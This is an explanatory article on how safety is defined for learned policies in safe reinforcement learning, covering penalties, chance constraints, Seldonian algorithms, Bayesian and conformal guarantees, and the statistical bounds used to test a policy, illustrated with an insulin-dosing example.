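# Defining safety for learned policies: constraints and the guarantees they allow

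## Policies, harm and data: the background

A learned policy is a decision rule that an algorithm produces from data. It takes in what a system observes and returns an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Engineers use such policies to control robots, cool data centres and fine-tune chatbots. They usually produce them by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm searches for the policy that collects the most numerical reward. When a bad decision can injure someone, a high average reward is not enough, and safe reinforcement learning studies what else is needed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning high-reward policies for problems where it is also important to perform reasonably well or to respect safety constraints. This definition does not specify what counts as a safety constraint. Researchers have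 defined the term in many ways, and a policy that satisfies one definition can violate another.

### An insulin-dosing policy

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with a single example. People with type 1 diabetes do not produce enough insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so many of them inject a dose before each meal. Too small a dose leaves glucose high, which harms health over the long term. Too large a dose brings on hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood glucose, which can cause confusion, coma and death. A bolus calculator is a small program that recommends the dose, and in 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, treated it as a policy to learn. Their calculator uses this formula:

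dose = (glucose reading − target) / CF + (grams of carbohydrate in the meal) / CR

The target is 108 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). CF and CR differ from person to person, and each pair of values is a different policy. Suppose the reading is 133 mg/dL and the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CF = 12.5 and CR = 10, the dose is 2 + 6 = 8 units. With CF = 10 and CR = 8.5, it is about 9.6 units. For the simulated patient that Thomas and colleagues studied, the first pair was close to the best available and the second caused frequent hypoglycaemia, so a small change in CF and CR was enough to turn a good policy into a harmful one.

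The symbol π stands for a policy. An **episode** is one complete run of the policy, here a day with three meals of random size at random times. A **trajectory** is the record of the episode, which here consists of the doses and a glucose reading for every minute from one midnight to the next. A **cost** is a number that scores the harm, and it is higher for worse harm. In the insulin study, each reading g below 108 scores (108 − g)²/1623, each reading at or above 108 scores 0, and the day's cost is the average of all 1,441 scores. Because meals vary, the same policy has different costs on different days. A policy therefore has a distribution of costs, and the average of that distribution is its expected cost.

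The standard mathematical model of all this is the **Markov decision process**. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, a rule for where episodes start, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action and not on anything earlier. In the example the state is the full condition of the patient's body, the action is the dose, and the transition probabilities describe the patient's metabolism and eating habits. The calculator works from much less than the full state, since it has only a glucose reading and an estimate of the meal. (A constrained decision process adds costs and limits on them.)

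Nobody knows the transition probabilities for a real patient, but a hospital might have a **data set**, D, of past trajectories. In the experiment, a physician first proposed a range for each number, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and the patient used a random pair from those ranges each day, because keeping to one pair would have generated no evidence about the others. A **learning procedure**, a, takes D and returns a policy, a(D). In the experiment, it chose among 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the physician's. If the patient had eaten differently that month, D would have been different, and the policy might have been too.

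### Why a penalty for harm is not a guarantee

Practitioners often try to make a learned policy safe by subtracting harm from the reward. If R is the reward for an episode and C its cost, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average of R − λC, where the weight λ sets how heavily harm counts. This often helps, but it does not guarantee safety, for two reasons.

One problem with penalising harm is that nobody knows the right penalty weight, λ, in advance. Thomas and colleagues show this on a simpler problem than insulin, predicting job applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés. They defined harm as the gap between two groups in average prediction error. Without a penalty, the gap was 0.67, on a scale where aptitudes mostly lie between −3 and 3. Bringing the average gap below 0.1 took a λ of about 4.9. They found that value by averaging over 1,000 data sets simulated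 from an invented population, which a user with one real data set cannot do. The right λ also differs between problems. When they predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students and penalised the same kind of gap between men and women, λ = 0.1 barely reduced the gap (0.26 grade points, against 0.28 without a penalty), while λ = 1 cut it to 0.04.

The other reason applies even if the user knows the perfect λ. The algorithm cannot compute the true average of R − λC. It can only estimate it from D, and the estimates are poor when D is small. The policy with the highest estimate then tends to be one whose estimate is too high by chance. A heavier penalty helps little, because if a policy's harm happens not to appear in the data, its estimated cost is zero, and so is its penalty for any λ. In the résumé problem, Thomas and colleagues found substantial discrimination even with large penalty weights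 when the training sets were small.

The same weakness appeared in the insulin experiment, which used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for pre-clinical testing. The reward already penalised low glucose, counting a reading below target twice as heavily as one equally far above it. A conventional procedure estimated the reward of each of the 27 candidates and returned the one with the highest estimate. Over 200 trials it often returned a policy that made low blood glucose more prevalent than under the physician's original range, and it needed roughly 75 days of data before such failures fell to about 5% of trials. A second procedure used the same estimates but changed the treatment only when the data gave high confidence that low blood glucose would not increase. It did not make the patient worse off in any trial. With little data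 it often left the treatment unchanged, but with five months of data it always found a change that met the confidence requirement.

This evidence is limited because the main results concern one simulated patient and the statistical test behind the "high confidence" is an approximation. More importantly, the insulin experiment tried only one penalty weight, so it did not test whether a heavier one would have fixed the problem. The argument about small samples and the résumé results suggest that it would not have, and I think most statisticians would accept that inference.

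 A penalty also fixes only the rate at which reward can pay for harm, and puts no ceiling on the harm itself.

### Where the definitions come from

The idea of stating the ceiling separately is older than reinforcement learning. In the 1950s Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds scheduled heating-oil production for Standard Oil of New Jersey, work they published in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958). Demand depended on the weather, which they first modelled as an opponent in a game. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues later recalled in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972) that "clairvoyant malevolence" was a poor description of the weather. The company aimed to meet all demand but had failed several times, so the researchers wanted a rule that would hold almost always. They developed the chance constraint, a condition that must hold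 with at least a stated probability, and Charnes and Cooper set out the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). Eitan Altman's 1999 work on constrained Markov decision processes gave reinforcement learning its usual model for limits on cost. In 2015 García and Fernández sorted research on safe reinforcement learning into families, according to whether a method changes the goal of learning or the way the algorithm explores. In the 2019 insulin paper, Thomas and colleagues moved the requirement from the policy to the learning procedure, which must rarely return an unsafe policy. They called such procedures Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

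### Four choices in a definition of safety

These approaches differ in what they count as harm, how they summarise it, where they set the threshold, and what "probability" ranges over.

It is not obvious what should count as harm. Under the insulin cost above, a normal day spent entirely at 100 mg/dL scores about 0.039. A day with a medical emergency, 20 minutes at 40 mg/dL, also scores about 0.039 if no other reading is below target. A cost that counted minutes below a danger threshold would distinguish the two days, as would a cost of 1 for any day with a severe episode and 0 for every other day. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 72 papers from 2017 to 2022. They found no general definition of risk, and the choice of reward values was often left to experts in the application.

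A summary turns a policy's many possible costs into one number, such as the average cost, the probability of a harmful event, or the average over the worst days. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common forms of constraint. They differ in whether they limit the total cost over an episode or the cost at each step, and in whether they must hold on average or with probability 1.

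The threshold sets how much harm is acceptable. It can be an absolute figure or a comparison, as in the insulin study, where the new policy must not produce more low blood glucose than the physician's. García and Fernández list choosing the threshold among the main drawbacks of constrained methods, because a badly chosen one is either too permissive or too restrictive. Thomas and colleagues still consider it easier to choose than λ, since a threshold is in the same units as the harm and a user can understand it without analysing the data first.

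Together, these three choices define a **constraint function**, g, which assigns a number to each policy. A policy counts as safe when g(π) is at most 0. For example, if the limit on average daily cost is 0.2, g(π) is the policy's expected daily cost minus 0.2.

"Safe with 95% probability" could mean that 95% of days under a given policy pass without harm, or that the learning procedure would return a safe policy from 95% of the data sets it might have received. Either claim can be true when the other is false.

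### Three policies with the same average harm

Three invented dosing policies illustrate the differences. Policy A causes harm of size 1 on one day in 10, policy B causes harm of size 10 on one day in 100, and policy C causes harm of size 100 on one day in 1,000. They cause no harm on other days. The last two columns of the table assume that days are independent.

| Policy | Harm on a bad day | Chance of a bad day | Average harm per day | Chance of no harm in 30 days | Chance of no harm in a year |
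|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 4% | under 0.1% |
| B | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 74% | 3% |
| C | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 97% | 69% |

A patient might reasonably prefer A, whose bad days are frequent but mild, or C, under which most years pass without incident. The averages are the same for all three policies, so they can't show which is safe. Adding a penalty to the reward doesn't help, because λ times 0.1 is the same for all three whatever the value of λ. Using the numbers 1, 10 and 100 also assumes that one of C's bad days is exactly as bad as a hundred of A's. Someone who thinks a coma is worse than any number of shaky afternoons would reject that scale.

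Trial data makes the choice even harder. In a month's trial, A will almost certainly cause some harm, while C will probably cause none, even though its bad days are by far the worst.

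## What the probability in a safety guarantee refers to

Policy B in the table above causes harm on one day in 100, and a month-long trial of B passes without harm 74% of the time. The first probability describes what B does when it runs, while the second describes the data a trial produces. Suppose a clinic tolerates harm on at most one day in 200, which makes B unsafe, and approves any policy that completes its trial without harm. The clinic would approve B 74% of the time with one-month trials and about 3% of the time with one-year trials. The longer trial makes the clinic's decision more reliable but doesn't change how often B causes harm.

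### Outcome tolerance and failure probability

The **outcome tolerance**, ε, is the share of episodes in which a policy may cause harm and still count as safe. The clinic has set ε at 0.5%. The **failure probability**, δ, is the largest allowed chance, over the random draw of data, that the learning procedure returns an unsafe policy. If the clinic also wants δ to be 5%, a one-month trial is much too short. Even a year is too short, because the 5% limit applies to every unsafe policy, not only B. A policy that causes harm on one day in 190 also exceeds ε, and it would have about a 15% chance of causing no harm during a one-year trial.

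Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) drew this distinction explicitly in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, an earlier version of the insulin paper. They point out that the chance that a policy causes harm is a property of the policy. Data cannot change that chance, but a learning procedure can use data to avoid returning policies for which it is high.

The two probabilities are easy to confuse, partly because researchers write them in almost the same way. Chance-constrained programming, the method of Charnes and Cooper, uses conditions of the form Pr(g(π, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε, where W is the situation the policy will face. A Seldonian algorithm satisfies Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where D is the data and a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns. (Thomas and colleagues write δ in both.) The chance constraint takes the policy as fixed and the situation as random, whereas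 in the Seldonian constraint the policy is random because it depends on random data. Chance-constrained methods also usually require the user to know the distribution of W, which nobody knows for a real patient.

One guarantee can contain both numbers. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a neural network that classifies tumours as benign or malignant. The user might call the network safe if the probability that it mistakes a malignant tumour for a benign one is at most 0.1%, so ε is 0.1%. With δ = 5%, the guarantee is that at least 95% of the data sets the procedure might receive would lead to a network that meets this limit. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 5%. A network trained on one of those data sets might miss 0.2% of malignant tumours, or half of them.

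### Two definitions that fail

The simpler requirement most people would ask for, "this policy is safe with probability 95%", does not work, as Thomas and colleagues explain in the supplement to the 2019 paper. Let S be the set of safe policies. The requirement is then Pr(π ∈ S) ≥ 0.95. But once the policy, the patient and the constraint function are fixed, nothing random is left. Meals vary from day to day, but g already averages over them. The calculator with CF = 10 and CR = 8.5 either causes more low blood glucose than the physician's range or it does not. The probability is therefore 0 or 1, and requiring at least 95% is the same as requiring that the policy be in S. Nobody knows in advance which policies are in S, so the requirement does not help find one.

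An obvious repair is to replace the probability with a degree of belief. The procedure calculates how strongly the data support the claim that each candidate is safe, discards every candidate that falls below 95%, and returns the best of the rest. Thomas and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that the set of permitted policies now depends on the data and is therefore random, whereas the designer's goals presumably are not. This objection is fairly weak, since the confidence intervals statisticians routinely use are random too. The second, much more serious objection is that the procedure can return an unsafe policy far more than 5% of the time.

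Suppose the search covers 100 candidates, all of them unsafe, and tests each on independent data with a test that an unsafe policy passes 5% of the time. The chance that none passes is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the procedure returns an unsafe policy 99.4% of the time, even though each test has an error rate of only 5%. The figure is 40% with 10 unsafe candidates and 75% with 27, the number of candidates in the insulin experiment.

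Real procedures usually test all their candidates on the same data, so the errors are not independent. Boole's inequality still bounds the chance of at least one error by the sum of the separate chances. The probability of returning an unsafe policy can therefore be as high as min{1, δ × number of candidates}, which reaches 1 with 20 candidates at δ = 5%. If the candidates are so alike that they all pass or fail together, the probability stays at 5%. A user will rarely know where between these extremes a problem lies. The weights of a neural network can take a practically unlimited number of values, so the bound for networks is 1.

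A test with a 5% error rate (δ = 0.05) is much less reliable for a policy that a search selected because it passed than for one chosen beforehand. One correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates, so with 100 candidates, each is tested at an error rate of 0.05%. This keeps the overall failure probability at or below 5%, but it requires stronger evidence for every candidate and is useless when the number of candidates is unlimited.

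### Constraining the learning procedure

Thomas and colleagues' solution is to place the requirement on the whole procedure, including the search:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is the share of possible data sets, weighted by how likely each one is, from which the procedure returns a safe policy. In a University of Massachusetts tutorial, the data set D also includes any random numbers the algorithm uses, so it accounts for all of the randomness. A learning procedure that satisfies the formula is called a Seldonian algorithm. Its designer must show that it satisfies the formula before anyone uses it, typically by having the algorithm choose one candidate policy with part of the data and test only that candidate on the rest.

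The guarantee describes what would happen over many repetitions. Suppose the insulin patient could live through the same month 1,000 times, with different meals each time, and the procedure produced a calculator from each month's data. With δ = 5%, one would expect at most about 50 of the 1,000 calculators to be unsafe. Researchers can do this in a simulator, as they did in the 200 trials of the insulin experiment. A real patient has only one month of data and one calculator, and cannot tell whether that calculator is unsafe.

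Thomas and colleagues compare their guarantee to "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of what an algorithm can learn from a limited sample. That theory requires a learner to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error rate on new cases is at most ε. "Probably" refers to the draw of the data, and "approximately correct" refers to the error rate allowed, ε. The main difference is that the user of a Seldonian algorithm chooses what g measures, which need not be an error rate.

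A Seldonian algorithm can also return "No Solution Found" instead of a policy if the data are too weak. Thomas and colleagues count this as safe, which is reasonable when a clinic can continue with its existing treatment, but less so when there is nothing to fall back on. δ therefore limits the share of all data sets that lead to an unsafe policy, not the share of returned policies that are unsafe. Suppose every candidate is unsafe, and the procedure returns one of them from 5% of data sets and No Solution Found from the other 95%. The procedure satisfies the definition with δ = 5%, even though every policy it returns is unsafe.

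Users can impose several constraints, each with its own g and δ. The definition then requires each constraint to hold with its own probability, which is weaker than requiring all of them to hold together. Suppose a calculator must limit both low and high blood glucose, each with 95% confidence. Up to 5% of data sets may lead to a calculator that breaks the first limit, and a different 5% to one that breaks the second, so the chance of satisfying both could be as low as 90%. With 10 constraints, it could be as low as 50%. A user who needs the constraints to hold jointly can merge them into one, for example by setting g to the larger of g₁ and g₂, or can divide δ between them. In the résumé problem, the gap between the two groups must stay within the limit in both directions, so Thomas and colleagues' algorithm tests each direction at δ/2.

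### The Bayesian alternative

A doctor who is about to prescribe a calculator has one data set, not 1,000 imaginary months of them, and may want to know how likely it is that this calculator is safe for this patient. A Bayesian guarantee puts a lower bound on that probability. The calculator is still either safe or unsafe, but the probability now measures the doctor's uncertainty about the patient's metabolism and habits, with the data held fixed. She starts with a **prior**, a probability distribution that expresses what she knew before seeing the data D, updates it using D, and requires that Pr(g(π) ≤ 0 | D) ≥ 1 − δ.

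The difference can be large. Take a test that unsafe policies pass 5% of the time and safe policies pass 95% of the time. If half of all candidate policies are safe, a policy that passes is safe with probability 95%. If only one candidate in 100 is safe, a policy that passes is safe with probability 16%, because most of the policies that pass are unsafe and passed by chance. The best argument for the Bayesian form is that the test's error rates are the same in both situations, so the doctor cannot tell from them which situation she is in.

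A Bayesian with the right prior also has no selection problem. Her probability takes all the data into account, so it remains correct when she picks the candidate that looks best. Averaged over the patients her prior describes, at most 5% of the policies she approves at the 95% level would be unsafe. This does not contradict the min{1, δ × number of candidates} result, which Thomas and colleagues state for measures of belief based on concentration inequalities. These inequalities bound how much a sample average is likely to differ from the true average, and they involve no prior.

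With the wrong prior, however, the problem returns. In the example with 100 unsafe candidates, suppose an analyst believes that each has an even chance of being safe, independently of the others, and uses a test with the error rates above. On average five candidates would pass, and the analyst would be 95% sure that each was safe, though none would be. So the disagreement is largely about whether a defensible prior exists. A hospital with records of thousands of similar patients may well have one. For a new kind of system with no track record, the prior is closer to a guess, and the guarantee is no more reliable than that guess. The Seldonian guarantee is the safer choice there because it needs no prior.

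### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods provide a guarantee about the next case rather than a policy. They rely on **exchangeability**, meaning every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally likely. If 99 past days and one new day are exchangeable, the new day has a 1% chance of being the most harmful of the 100 (ignoring ties), whatever the distribution of harm. Conformal risk control uses this symmetry to choose a setting, such as the cut-off above which a system acts, so that the expected loss on the next case is at most a chosen limit, α. It bases the choice on calibration data, a set of past cases with known losses.

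This average is over both the calibration data and the next case, so α combines the two probabilities that ε and δ limit separately. Suppose α is 5%, and a procedure returns a harmless policy from half of all data sets and a policy that causes harm in 10% of episodes from the other half. The average is 5%, which meets the limit. But with ε = 5%, half of the data sets lead to an unsafe policy, far more than δ = 5% allows. A procedure can also satisfy ε = 5% and δ = 5% but exceed α. If 5% of data sets lead to a policy that causes harm in every episode, and the rest lead to one that causes harm in 5% of episodes, the average is 9.75%.

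A user can apply Markov's inequality to turn a bound on the average probability of harm into one that holds for most data sets. If the average is at most α, then the share of data sets that lead to a policy with a harm probability of ε or more is at most α/ε. To keep that share to δ = 5% with ε = 5%, α has to be 0.25%, which is 20 times stricter than ε.

Selection is a problem for conformal methods too. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that a system that estimates the risk of every candidate and picks the most ambitious one that still looks safe will tend to pick one whose risk it has underestimated. Their method starts from two policies, one that the user knows to be safe and one optimised for performance. It creates a range of policies between them by capping how much more likely any action can be than it is under the safe policy. Raising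 the cap moves the policy from the safe one towards the optimised one. The method reweights the safe policy's data to estimate the risk at each cap. It then looks for the highest cap where the estimate, including a margin for the unseen next case, is no more than α at that cap and at every lower cap it has tried.

The original version of conformal risk control required that a more cautious setting never increase the loss. This holds for some problems, but a policy between a safe one and an optimised one may be riskier than either. Prinster and colleagues drop the requirement and instead assume that losses change smoothly with the setting and that replacing one data point would not change the chosen setting much. Their guarantee holds for finite samples, but it still limits expected loss and does not give a confidence level for the particular policy the user ends up with.

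### A conformal rule for deciding whom to treat

The same question about what is random arises when a policy decides who receives a treatment. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, consider treatments whose outcome is either good or bad. A person counts as harmed if the policy treats them and their outcome is bad, when it would have been good without treatment. The guarantee is that

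Pr(the policy treats the new person and the treatment harms them) ≤ α

The probability is taken over both the labelled data used to learn the policy and the new person. Among 1,000 new people, the expected number harmed is therefore at most 1,000α. The guarantee does not bound the probability of harm under the policy learned from one particular data set, or the share of treated people who are harmed. As Jin and Egami note, a policy that treats people at random with probability α trivially satisfies the guarantee, and it would do so even if the treatment harmed everyone who received it.

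The difficulty is that nobody ever observes the same person both with and without treatment, so even past data do not show who was harmed. Jin and Egami count a past participant as possibly harmed if they received the treatment and did badly, or did not receive it and did well. This includes everyone who was or would have been harmed, along with many who were not, so it errs on the side of caution. A model then scores each person by how promising they look as a candidate for treatment. For a new person, the procedure calculates:

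p = (1 + number of possibly harmed participants who look at least as promising) / (1 + number of participants)

The procedure treats the new person only if p is at most α. With 399 participants and α = 2.5%, it treats them if no more than nine possibly harmed participants look at least as promising. Among all 400 people, including the new one, some would be harmed by the treatment, and the procedure can harm the new person only if they are one of the 10 most promising in that group. Since all 400 people are exchangeable, the chance of this is at most 10 in 400, or 2.5%. This bound does not depend on the quality of the model, although a poor model will lead the procedure to treat the wrong people or too few of them.

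This simple version applies to experiments that assign treatment by a fair coin flip. Jin and Egami extend it to other experiments and to observational records, where doctors or patients chose the treatment and researchers must estimate how likely each person was to receive it. Only some of the resulting claims hold for finite samples, and the others are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit.

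| Data | Claim | Type of claim | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment with known treatment probabilities | Harm rate is at most α | Finite-sample | New person comes from the same population |
| Experiment with known treatment probabilities | Average outcome reaches the best that the safety limit permits | Asymptotic | Outcome models converge to the truth |
| Observational records | Harm rate is at most α | Asymptotic | Either the treatment model or the outcome models converge to the truth |
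| Observational records | Any excess over α shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, for n records | Asymptotic | Both converge, and fast enough |

The claims about observational records also need technical regularity conditions, and they assume that the records include every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Jin and Egami state the claim in the last row for a given data set, so, unlike in the other rows, the harm rate is a probability over the new person alone. The claim in the third row matters most for a hospital that has only its own records, and it provides no guarantee at any particular sample size. In simulations where both models were wrong, the harm rate exceeded the target, though only moderately.

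Jin and Egami also tried the method on data from an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. They set α at 2.5% and counted an outcome as good if the person's belief score ended below 50. The estimated harm rate was 3.9% for treating all 667 people in the test group and 2.5% for the learned policy, which treated 605 of them. An estimated 25% had good outcomes under this policy, compared with 27% if everyone had the conversation and 10% if nobody did. The harm estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate for this policy could be above 3%, although the estimate is designed to err on the high side. A rate above 2.5% would not contradict the theorem, because the theorem limits the average over all the data sets the experiment could have produced.

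## Writing a constraint down and testing it on data

To obtain a guarantee of the form Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, a user has to specify g. They can do this by describing harm in a way that lets the learning procedure estimate g from data, since nobody knows the value of g(π) for even one policy. UMass describes three interfaces for this: labelling harmful outcomes, supplying a function that estimates g, and typing a formula.

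### Stating the constraint

The simplest way to write a constraint is to have the user label each recorded episode as harmful (1) or not (0). A policy's average label, over all the episodes it could produce, is its probability of harm. If the user subtracts ε from every label, the average becomes g, which is at most 0 exactly when the probability of harm is at most ε. The University of Massachusetts' *Advanced Topics* explains that the user can instead subtract the labels that the current policy would receive, so that the constraint requires the new policy to cause harm no more often than the current one.

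Labelling suits harms that are easy to recognise but hard to define. *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger. Few people could write a formula for that event, but anyone could label a recording of it. The method is less convenient for systems that make predictions. The user has to label every answer a classifier could give for each person in the data. A predicted grade can be any number, so the user has to write a rule that assigns the labels.

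A user who knows some statistics can supply a function ĝ that turns each data point into an unbiased estimate of g(π), meaning a number whose expected value is g(π). If the harm is a gap between men and women in average prediction error, ĝ can pair each man in the data with a woman and subtract her error from his. The average over many pairs will approach the true gap. The user does not need to know the gap for any particular model.

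Some quantities have no unbiased estimate. One example is the "80% rule" from US employment law, which compares the rates at which an employer hires two groups and requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher. The average of many estimated ratios is generally not the true ratio. Stephen Giguere, one of the authors of the 2019 insulin paper, proposed an interface that handles such cases. The designer builds in estimates of common quantities, called base variables. One is the false positive rate, which is the share of truly negative cases that a model labels positive. The user then types a formula, such as:

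g(π) = |false positive rate of group 1 − false positive rate of group 2| − 0.01

This g is at most 0 when the two rates differ by no more than one percentage point.

### Combining the confidence intervals

The software computes a confidence interval for each base variable. It then works through the formula one operation at a time, keeping track of the lowest and highest value that each result could have. The numbers in this example are invented:

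| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for group 1 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Rate for group 2 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| Difference | −0.012 | 0.007 |
| Absolute difference | 0 | 0.012 |
| Absolute difference − 0.01 | −0.010 | 0.002 |

The lowest difference combines group 1's lowest rate with group 2's highest, and the highest difference combines group 1's highest rate with group 2's lowest. The upper bound on g is 0.002, which is above 0, so the model fails the test even though the midpoints of the two intervals are only a quarter of a percentage point apart. The model may well be fair, but the data are too weak to establish that.

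The final interval is reliable only if all the intervals for the base variables are correct. The example has four bounds that could be wrong, an upper and a lower one for each group. If the software allows each bound a 1.25% chance of error, then by Boole's inequality the overall chance of an error is at or below δ = 5%. The software doesn't have to allocate any of δ to the constant 0.01 because its value is known.

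These smaller shares make the intervals wider, so the user needs more data. Suppose the software uses Hoeffding's inequality, described below, and the two groups have identical error rates in the sample. The user would then need about 88,000 truly negative cases from each group to pass the test. If the user instead supplied a ĝ that estimated the difference directly from pairs, about 74,000 pairs would be enough.

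The way the user writes the formula also affects the width of the interval. *Confidence intervals for causal effects in sequential decision making* (2026) applies the same technique to formulas that contain many probabilities, and divides δ by the number of probabilities. It obtains a tighter interval from a factored formula than from the expanded version, because interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as if it could have a different value. For example, if x is between 0.4 and 0.5, interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.1 to 0.1 for x − x, which is always 0. The paper also divides δ among fewer intervals when a variable has only two possible values, because an interval for the probability of one value gives an interval for the other.

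### Splitting the data, choosing a candidate and testing it

Besides computing an upper bound on g for a given policy, the software has to find a policy worth testing. Thomas and colleagues first split the data into candidate data and safety data, which make up 20% and 80% of the total in their regression algorithm. The algorithm uses the candidate data to choose a single policy, the candidate. It then runs a safety test, which uses the safety data to compute an upper bound on the candidate's g that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound is at most 0, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found. With several constraints, the candidate has to pass the test for each one.

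The algorithm chooses the candidate before it looks at the safety data, so the safety test has the same error rate as a test on one policy chosen in advance. Returning the candidate is an error only if it is unsafe, meaning its true g is above 0. An unsafe candidate can pass only if the upper bound is below the true value of g, which happens with probability at most δ. This proof holds however the algorithm chose the candidate, even by training a neural network or picking a policy at random, as long as it did not use the safety data.

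The choice of candidate affects how often the algorithm returns a policy. The algorithm chooses the policy that performs best on the candidate data among those it predicts will pass the safety test, because the best performer overall would often fail. It predicts whether a policy will pass by computing the same bound from the candidate data, but using the size of the safety data, since that is how many points the real test will use. The prediction tends to be too optimistic, because a policy selected for looking safe on the candidate data looks safe partly by luck. The University of Massachusetts' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* therefore doubles the margin of error in the prediction, a step it calls "a hack". The safety test uses the normal margin, so the doubling does not affect the guarantee.

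How to split the data between choosing a candidate and testing its safety is also a matter of judgment. Using more data to choose the candidate leads to a better one but leaves less for the safety test, which loosens the bound. The University of Massachusetts lists the best split as an open problem.

A user who receives No Solution Found does not learn why. There may have been too little data, the candidate may have been harmful, or the constraints may be impossible to satisfy. Thomas and colleagues give an example of impossible constraints from the résumé problem. The two groups differ in average aptitude, so no single linear model can give both groups similar average predictions and similar average errors. A user who requires both should almost always get No Solution Found, however much data they have.

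Trying another candidate on the same safety data after a failed test brings back the selection problem, so the University of Massachusetts requires entirely new safety data for each new run. Prinster and colleagues note that a Seldonian algorithm also cannot regulate a policy that someone else has already trained. A user could still run the safety test on such a policy, but could only accept or reject it. Prinster and colleagues' conformal method can adjust how far the policy departs from a safe one.

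When there are only a few candidates, an algorithm can skip the split and test all of them on all the data. Thomas and colleagues did this in the insulin study, dividing δ by 28 to account for the 27 candidates and the existing treatment. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) also starts from a fixed list of policies, for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. Its algorithm tests each policy against every constraint and every possible type of teammate. It returns the passing policy with the highest estimated reward, or "NO SOLUTION" if none passes.

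### Two upper bounds

The safety test needs a formula for the upper bound. Suppose the safety data contain m points, and let Z be the value of ĝ at each point and Z̄ the average of these values. **Hoeffding's inequality** guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g(π) ≤ Z̄ + b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Here b is the width of Z's range, which is 1 if Z is a harm label. The inequality assumes that the data points are independent and come from the same distribution, and that the user knows the range. It holds for any sample size and any shape of distribution.

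The **Student t bound** uses the spread of the data instead of the range:

g(π) ≤ Z̄ + t × s / √m

Here s is the sample standard deviation and t comes from a standard statistical table (about 1.65 for large samples when δ = 5%). This bound also needs independent data from a single distribution. It further assumes that Z̄ is normally distributed. By the central limit theorem, this is approximately true for large samples, but it is rarely exactly true for real data.

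Suppose a policy caused harm in 20 of 1,000 test episodes, and the user tolerates harm in at most 5% of episodes. With δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 5.9% on the policy's harm rate, so the policy fails, but the t bound gives 2.7%, so it passes. To pass with Hoeffding's inequality at the same observed harm rate, the policy would need about 1,700 test episodes. Hoeffding's inequality gives a higher bound because it covers the worst distribution within the range, while the t bound relies on the spread in the sample, which can be badly misleading when harm is rare.

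Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm **quasi-Seldonian** if its guarantee depends on reasonable but false assumptions, such as exact normality. They add that a designer can't make such an algorithm Seldonian by declaring that it is only for normally distributed data if people will use it on other data. They defend using quasi-Seldonian algorithms on the grounds that scientists routinely rely on t-tests, even in high-risk medical research. This defence is fair when m is large and no single observation can have much effect on the average, but it is less convincing for rare and severe harms.

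The t bound is useful in practice because it needs much less data than the Hoeffding bound. In the résumé problem, Thomas and colleagues allowed a gap of at most 0.1 between the groups' average errors and set δ at 5%. The Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time, while the t version needed about 10,000. Over 200 trials at each sample size, the Hoeffding version never returned a model that exceeded the limit, and the t version did so less than 5% of the time.

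### Testing a new policy on an old policy's data

An algorithm can test a classifier by running it on recorded cases and counting the errors. An insulin policy is harder to test because a different dose would have led to different glucose readings, which nobody recorded. **Importance sampling** deals with this by giving more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have made more likely.

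The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by the policy's probability of the action, π(a | s), and the transition probability, P(s′ | s, a). To find the weight, w, divide the trajectory's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. The starting and transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel out. For an episode of T steps, this leaves:

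w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | s_T) / π_old(a_T | s_T)]

The algorithm can therefore calculate w without any information about the patient's metabolism, using only the probability each policy assigns to the recorded actions. If an episode is three times as likely under the new policy, its cost counts three times. The average of w × cost is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected cost, because each episode appears in the data with its probability under the old policy, and multiplying by w converts that into its probability under the new one.

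The method requires overlap, meaning the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. Otherwise, some of the new policy's trajectories, and any harm they cause, could never appear in the data. For example, if the old policy always takes the same action in a given state, the data provide no evidence about any other action there.

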